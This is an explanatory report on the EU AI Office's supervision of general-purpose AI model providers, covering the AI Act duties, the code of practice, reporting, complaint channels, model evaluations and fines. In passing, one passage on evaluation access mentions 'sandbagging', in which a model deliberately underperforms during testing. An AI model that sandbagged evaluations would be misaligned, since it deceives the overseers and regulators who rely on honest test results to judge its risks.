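# How the EU AI Office monitors providers of general-purpose AI models, and what following an approved code of practice proves

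## Who supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU, and what must their providers do?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or recruitment software. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose AI models on which many of those products run. Companies that offer such models in the EU have duties under Chapter V, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, checks through its AI Office whether they fulfil them. The companies may follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they do. What this proves in law is open to argument, because the Act attaches a "presumption of conformity" only to European technical standards, not to the code. Under such a presumption, the authorities must assume that a company that meets the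 standard meets the law, until someone shows otherwise.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed the supervision of AI systems considerably but did not change model providers' duties in Articles 53 and 55.

### Models, providers and downstream providers

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as ChatGPT, from AI models, such as the OpenAI models that generate ChatGPT's answers. Under the amended definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a model is general-purpose if it has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it markets them.

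Because no one can measure "significant generality" directly, the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, which the law firm Freshfields summarised in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, use the amount of computation in training as an indicator. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, which would have included more models. The criterion is indicative, so a large model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, while a smaller one with broad abilities still can. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

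A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, whether for money or free of charge. The AI Act applies wherever the provider is based, so OpenAI in San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral AI in Paris (Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

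"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's examples include offering the model through a programming interface, a download from a public repository, a chatbot on a website or a phone app. They also include using a model only within the company, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

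A downstream provider builds an AI system that includes a model. The legal definition covers a company that integrates its own model, but usually the model is someone else's. The downstream provider is then responsible for the system, and the model's provider is responsible for the model. However, if a company supplies a model outside the EU and has clearly ruled out the EU market, a customer who brings the model there anyway becomes its provider.

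According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifying or fine-tuning a model does not automatically make someone a provider. Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For example, someone who adapts a model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train would become a provider by using more than 10^24 operations to modify it. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

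### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because those models can pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to models' "high-impact capabilities" and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's notice of 3 August 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists as examples cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

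High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard changes as models advance, it would be hard to apply on its own. Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces verbatim, therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about eleven and a half days to reach that threshold.

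The computation threshold is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and the Act allows for error in both directions. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve. Computation is useful as a measure because a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. A provider that can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold may therefore have to notify the Commission before training is over.

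### The duties

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models at every level of capability. In the text as amended to July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- draw up technical documentation on the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
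- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the wishes of rightsholders who have opted their works out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

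Of these documents, only the summary has to be public. The technical documentation stays with the provider until an authority asks for it, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the provider complies.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. According to Freshfields, a licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial or research use, or if it requires payment above a certain number of users. The provider must publish the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and information on the model's architecture and use. It must not make money from the model itself, though it may sell optional services around it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

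Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing, marketing or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

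It is not entirely clear when these duties begin. The Commission expects providers to assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout a model's life, which its guidelines define as starting with the first large pre-training run, the main phase of training. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. The most likely combined reading is that a company that markets its model must have managed the risks during training too, while a company that abandons a model before marketing it has no obligations. The early duty to notify does not fit easily with that reading.

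Neither article contains many hard numbers. The Act does not specify how much detail is "sufficiently detailed" or how much cybersecurity is "adequate".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it in three chapters. The transparency chapter covers documentation for authorities and downstream providers, the copyright chapter covers the copyright policy, and the safety and security chapter covers Article 55, so it applies only to models with systemic risk. The public training summary follows a separate template, which the Commission issued two weeks after the Code. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and Meta has not. Once the Commission has assessed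 a code as adequate, taking utmost account of the member states' views, providers may rely on it "to demonstrate compliance" until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### The AI Office and the Commission

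Article 3 of the Act describes the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and it has no separate legal existence. Every mention of the AI Office in the Act therefore refers to the Commission. An order or a fine is a Commission decision, even if AI Office staff did all the work behind it. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models in Chapter V. Article 88, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces in *Article 88*, gives it "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs action against a model provider can ask the Commission to use its powers, but it cannot open its own case under Chapter V. It can still request a provider's technical documentation, and it receives reports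 of serious incidents where appropriate.

AI systems are supervised differently from general-purpose AI models. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls the overall arrangement a hybrid model because the member states and the Commission share enforcement. Three bodies support them: the AI Board, in which each member state has one representative; the scientific panel, which has 60 members; and an advisory forum.

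The July 2026 amendment redrew the line between Brussels and the national authorities. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of AI systems:

- systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

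The wording about the corporate group is meant to avoid splitting supervision when one subsidiary trains a model and another sells the chatbot. National authorities remain in charge of some exceptions within the first group of systems: AI in products under EU product-safety law, AI for critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that the EU's own institutions use.

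The AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the models it runs on. If a Dutch travel agency builds a booking assistant on one of those models, the Dutch authorities supervise the assistant and the AI Office still supervises the model. The AI Office's powers over systems, in the new Articles 75a to 75d, are separate from its powers over models.

### The timetable

The duties and the power to enforce them arrived a year apart. The dates appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

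- 2 August 2025: the duties begin to apply. Providers that bring out a new model after this date must comply from the start.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission can enforce the duties, for instance by demanding information, ordering a provider to reduce risks or imposing fines.
- 2 August 2027: providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply as well.

For the first twelve months, providers had binding duties, but the Commission could not punish breaches. During that year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as technical compliance dialogues with providers.

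The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Besides getting extra time, providers of older models need not retrain a model to make up for what they failed to do in the past if retraining is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. They may also leave gaps where information about the training data no longer exists, provided they disclose and justify them. The Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run onwards, unless another company significantly modifies it. A provider's own 2026 update of a model first released in early 2025 would therefore seem to fall under the 2027 deadline, while a newly trained model from the same company has been subject to enforcement since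 August 2026.

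## How does the AI Office find out whether a provider is complying?

The AI Office gets most of its information about a provider from the provider. Providers send some documents without being asked and keep others until the Office requests them. Customers, employees and independent experts can also give the Office information.

The legal basis for this work is Article 89, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Under its first paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, the AI Office "may take the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". The paragraph does not list the actions, but reading a provider's published reports or asking its staff for a meeting would seem to qualify. The word "may" also lets the Office decide whom to check and how often.

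Adherence to a code is one of the things the Office monitors under Article 89. The article does not require the Office to conclude that a signatory that has done everything in the Code has met Articles 53 and 55, and it does not make every broken commitment a breach of the Act. In practice the Code still works as a checklist, because the European Commission intends to focus its enforcement on adherence where a provider follows the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, one of the Code's stated objectives is to "enable the AI Office to assess compliance" by providers that rely on it.

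### Notifications of models with systemic risk

To check compliance with the extra duties for the most capable models, the Office must know which models those are. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. Usually this means crossing 10^25 operations. The notification must include the information that demonstrates this. A provider can contest the classification by sending arguments with the notification, but the extra duties apply if the Commission finds those arguments insufficiently substantiated.

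This relies on companies to count their own computation and notify the Commission. A company might underestimate the figure, or might not recognise that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities. The Commission can designate a model that nobody notified, but only once it knows about the model. It must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, so outsiders could notice if a well-known model is missing.

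There may also be too many notifications. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. But in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the classification. Otherwise, the Office could spend much of its time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

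### Documents that providers keep

The AI Office can request a provider's technical documentation for its own checks. Under the Code's transparency chapter, it may also request it on behalf of a national authority that strictly needs the information, for example to assess a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model.

The safety and security chapter also requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations, safety mitigations and, as far as they know, how it fits into AI systems. They must retain these descriptions for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing particular methods.

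The AI Office can ask a provider for information informally or use its legal power to request it, but either way it has to know what to ask for. Signatories to the code of practice do not have to keep the record of their decisions in one place, and may compile it once the Office asks. This saves paperwork, but a file that a company compiles after a problem has surfaced is weaker evidence of what its managers knew beforehand.

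### What signatories of the safety chapter send

Signatories that offer models with systemic risk must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, a Model Report for each model and reports of serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must therefore send these documents and show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Providers submit documents confidentially through the EU SEND platform.

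The Framework is a company's general plan for managing systemic risk. Under the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the company must use the Framework to define levels of risk, explain which risks it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards required at each level. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must approve the Framework at least two weeks before it markets the model, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission.

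Signatories must review the Framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. The review must cover any times the company did not follow its own Framework, and why. This would be useful to a supervisor, but the measure on notifying the AI Office mentions only the Framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the review.

The Model Report applies the plan to a particular model. It must contain:

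- a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of all evaluations relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- a description of the safety mitigations and their limitations;
- any available reports from independent external evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
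- a high-level account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples make it harder for a provider to present a flattering average, because the Office can see what the model actually produced and can ask for more samples. The conditions for failure are useful later, when new evidence appears. If a provider has argued that its model is safe because users cannot get around a certain filter, it has to revisit that argument once someone publishes a way around the filter.

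The main deadlines are:

| Event | What the signatory sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves its Framework or an update | The unredacted Framework | 5 business days |
| The model goes on the market | The Model Report | By the same time |
| The company approves an updated Model Report | The updated report | 5 business days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An initial incident report | 2 days |
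| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | An initial incident report | 5 days |
| A person's death | An initial incident report | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | An initial incident report | 15 days |

The Office may receive the Model Report on the day of release, and the Code does not require the signatory to wait for an answer. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send an interim version with its justification for proceeding and any important changes to the wider risk landscape. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office has the full evaluation results.

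After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. If a planned change to the model requires an update, the signatory must finish the update before marketing the change. It must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

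The deadlines for incident reports run from the moment the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must report even if it only suspects that a causal link is reasonably likely. The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must update the report at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 55 does not set a timetable for these reports.

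Providers may not hear about incidents involving their models. For example, if a counselling app gives a user dangerous advice, the app's operator may never tell the company that made the underlying model. Signatories must therefore look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents. Near misses do not require a separate incident report, but they can be grounds for updating the Model Report.

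All these documents reflect what the provider chose to test and how it interpreted the results. Even if the provider reports honestly, the documents can omit a risk that nobody at the company thought to look for.

### Informal talks and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office began gathering information before Article 89 applied. From August 2025, the European Commission expected providers of new models to "informally collaborate" with its technical staff. Providers of models with systemic risk were already legally required to notify the Commission.

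The Commission promised to help signatories that did not implement every commitment immediately after signing. It would assume they were acting in good faith and would not necessarily treat the delay as a breach. It said the Code's cybersecurity measures, for example, could take time. The promise probably made companies more willing to admit gaps, but they may be more guarded now that the same Office can start proceedings against them.

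Signatories also discuss the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. Its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and it first met on 30 January 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office presented ways to use data on how people use a released model in assessing its risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company might advance its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. The Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. On copyright,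 it reviewed the commitment to let rightsholders find out about a signatory's web crawlers, which collect pages for training, and whether they obey websites' instructions.

These meetings help the Office see where companies interpret the same commitment differently. The Office is much less likely to learn of a breach this way, since few companies would admit one in front of their competitors.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

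The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. A missing copyright policy breaches Article 53 but would not normally be grounds for an alert.

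*Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (SpringLex, 2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. This makes it harder for one expert's personal preoccupation to trigger an alert, but it could also delay a warning about a fast-moving risk.

After informing the AI Board of an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to. The recital explaining this provision (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*) is a little stronger and describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, so it has had little time to establish a practice.

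### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that a provider leaves out of its reports, such as a failed test or a decision to ignore one. The experts behind the safety chapter recommended a dedicated reporting channel for employees in July 2025, and the AI Office opened one that November. Contractors, shareholders, board members and others with a professional connection to a provider can also use it.

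According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can report to the AI Office anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) states that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether the case falls within its remit, and gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

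At first, the tool offered confidentiality, but people who reported a breach of the AI Act had no automatic legal protection against retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered these reports. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the rules, the directive also protects suppliers, job applicants and former workers.

An employer may still be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report, for example if it describes a meeting that only four people attended. It is also unclear how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that American insiders may qualify for protection through the SEC, the US securities regulator. The Code lists refraining from retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than banning retaliation.

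### Complaints

The AI Office has two complaint channels. The more general one, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, is open to any person or organisation, but it covers only AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision. The Commission expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so someone can use the tool to complain about ChatGPT as a product, but not about the documentation or copyright policy for the models behind it.

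The other channel covers Articles 53 to 55, but only downstream providers can use it. A novelist who believes a model provider ignored an opt-out from text and data mining therefore cannot use either channel to complain about the provider's copyright policy. The novelist can still write to the Office, but Article 89 gives rightsholders no right to lodge a complaint.

Suppose a Dutch company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software runs on a model that an American provider first released in spring 2026. To prepare for the rules on high-risk systems, the company asks the provider about the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider sends a marketing brochure and does not answer two reminders.

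The company should first check that the provider is already required to give it the information. The model is not open-source, and it was released too late to qualify for the 2027 deadline for older models, so the company can allege a breach of Article 53.

The company fills in and signs the form from the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) and emails it to the AI Office. It can write in Dutch. It must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, and say which provisions the model provider has breached and why. The company attaches the brochure and its unanswered emails.

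The company then gets a reference number, and the Office examines the complaint. If the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit, the Office tells the company so. Otherwise, the Office would naturally ask the provider for its documentation and compare it with what the company received. The provider may have written proper documentation but failed to pass it on, or may never have written any. If the provider signed the transparency chapter, either failure would also suggest that it has not adhered to the Code, since signatories commit to giving downstream providers this information.

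The company cannot complain anonymously. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a provider that is the subject of a complaint can get access to the file to defend itself, according to the channel's privacy statement, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land. The Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing it. A small company that depends on one supplier may well decide not to complain for fear of damaging the relationship.

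Even a well-founded complaint may not get the company its documents quickly. Article 89 lets the company complain, but it sets no deadline for the Commission and does not require an investigation. Meanwhile, the company has to keep negotiating with the provider or move its software to another model.

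## What can the AI Office do when it suspects a breach?

When the AI Office suspects a breach, it intends to talk to the provider first. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Those powers allow it to request information (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate the model (Article 92), request measures such as withdrawing the model (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

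The law requires only some of the steps in Articles 91 to 93 to be taken in order, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers as escalating in sequence. The Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it requested is insufficient, and the Commission can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. Otherwise, the Commission can skip steps. For example, it can fine a provider for a missing copyright policy without first asking the provider to adopt one.

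The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the powers took effect. The Commission published a draft in March and changed several rules after industry groups and campaigners commented.

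### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, measures or access to a model. The provider cannot insist on one at any of these steps. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory before any request for access, because the Office might find the answers to its questions in the provider's existing documents. The final regulation does not make it compulsory.

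The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. It does not need to suspect a breach first. It can also request information that the scientific panel needs for its work, if the panel substantiates its request. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.

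A provider risks a fine if it fails to answer any request under Article 91, or if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. In EU competition law, by contrast, the Commission can choose between a binding decision and a simple request, which a company may decline to answer. An AI provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to decide in advance who will handle requests and who will check the answers for accuracy.

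Article 91 applies only to the provider, so the AI Office cannot use it to demand records from a cloud company that hosts the model or from a customer who had trouble with the model.

### Evaluating the model

A provider's documents may not settle whether there was a breach. Suppose a provider reports that its model cannot find unknown security flaws in software on its own, and outside researchers then publish evidence that it can. If the AI Office asks for the provider's test results and finds that they cover only an earlier version of the model, it could test the current version itself.

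Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office can check whether any provider complies with the Act if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only those posed by models classified as having systemic risk. The second ground doesn't require it to request information first, so in the example it could have gone straight to testing. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

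A qualified alert from the scientific panel is one reason the Office may carry out an evaluation. Koivula and Koch point out that the Office must decide within two weeks of an alert whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93.

To get access to the model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which prevents a provider from offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The access may include:

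- a programming interface, through which evaluators send the model inputs and receive its outputs;
- the source code and the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The list is not exhaustive. Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so the implementing regulation is much more specific about how much access the AI Office can have.

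BSA objected most strongly to sharing the weights. Anyone who obtains them can fine-tune the model and use it for other purposes, and in a 2024 report the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways attackers might steal them. BSA argued that the AI Office could achieve its aims through a controlled interface or a secure environment on the provider's side.

Uuk (2026) took the opposite view in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He argued that evaluators who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss serious risks. He cited a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR warned that its set-up was not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could.

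Uuk's argument justifies deep access for only some investigations. Checking whether a provider has a copyright policy, for example, doesn't require the weights. The final regulation partly reflects this, because it requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The draft wording quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) did not include that requirement. The Commission can also set conditions on access, so it could agree to inspect the weights on the provider's premises instead of taking a copy.

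BSA also pointed out that many providers do not control the infrastructure that runs their models. For example, thousands of organisations may run copies of an open-source model on their own servers. The final regulation does not say that access covers only infrastructure the provider controls, but it would be hard to call a provider negligent for not giving access to servers that belong to someone else.

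### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. With such logs, the provider could see which questions the evaluators ask and adjust the model to give better answers.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, argued in its response *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that this conflicts with the Act's cybersecurity duty. A company uses logs to detect intruders and reconstruct what they did. Without logs, it could not tell whether an evaluator had copied something or whether an attacker had taken over the evaluator's account. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments that keep the logs but hide them from people who could misuse them.

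That seems a better solution where it is technically possible, and the regulation allows it because the Commission does not have to demand that providers stop logging. The only visible concession in the final text is that providers may have to "disable" logging measures, rather than "disable and remove" them as in the draft.

A provider that considers a demand for access excessive can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but it must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends the decision. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had criticised the draft regulation for offering no way to contest the terms of access before complying, and the final regulation does not add one.

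### Independent experts

The AI Office can carry out an evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission normally chooses these experts after an open call, and it may keep a standing list of suitable people. It can also appoint experts directly from the scientific panel or use the EU's procurement procedures.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must take into account:

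- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission.

These are factors to weigh, so a contract with a provider eight months ago does not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk compared the draft unfavourably with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He also noted that research funding or free computing access can create dependence even without formal employment. But he accepted that few people can evaluate the most capable models and that many of those people work for providers. He proposed letting them move freely from providers into this expert role until August 2028 and applying stricter rules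 afterwards.

The Commission adopted some of the suggestions. Experts must now declare their interests, and providers may submit reasoned observations if they doubt an expert's independence or competence. The Commission can end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The rules do not ban experts from joining a provider after the evaluation, so an expert could still write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

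CCIA Europe had a different worry about the scientific panel, that members who raise an alert about a model and then evaluate it may look for evidence that they were right. The final regulation does not prevent this, although the Commission could easily avoid it by choosing outside experts or members who voted against the alert to do the evaluation.

### Requesting measures and accepting commitments

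The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, under which most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
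- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Despite the polite wording, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request risks a fine.

The Commission's power to request compliance under Article 93 does not extend to Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If the AI Office learns that a provider protects its model's weights poorly, the Commission cannot simply use Article 93 to ask it to comply with the cybersecurity duty. It can evaluate the model and then request mitigation, restrict the model's availability, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55. Oddly, the Commission can more easily request the withdrawal of a model than better protection for its weights. In practice, the prospect of a fine may persuade the provider to fix the problem during a dialogue.

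A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. In the earlier example, it might promise to give only vetted security firms access to the model's hacking abilities. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies without a formal finding that they broke the law. This is quicker than a contested case, but it leaves open whether the original conduct was legal, so other providers learn less from it.

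If a provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the case and pursue the underlying breach, but breaking the commitment is not a separate ground for a fine under Article 101.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers also have procedural rights at this stage, under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. Article 18 requires an authority to state its grounds, inform the company of its legal remedies and normally give it at least ten working days to comment before taking a measure. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

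### Interim measures

An evaluation could take months, and a dangerous model could do a lot of damage in that time. The implementing regulation therefore allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination, though the provider may later disprove it.

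The power to impose interim measures on models is the most legally vulnerable part of the implementing regulation, because such a regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, so the Commission had invented a power over models. It also warned that banning a model could affect many products built on it, and that a ban might be unworkable for open-source models, which people may already have downloaded.

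Uuk defended the power as necessary for credible product safety law. He wanted the text to let the Commission use it after opening proceedings as well, and to confirm explicitly that it covers models already on the market, but the final version does neither.

CCIA Europe's objection has some merit. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine, and an emergency ban does not obviously fall under either. But Article 93 already allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, without requiring an evaluation first, so the Commission could achieve much the same result with a clearer legal basis. It may have to do so, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

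### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 200 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 15 million |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million |
| EUR 10 billion | EUR 300 million | EUR 300 million |

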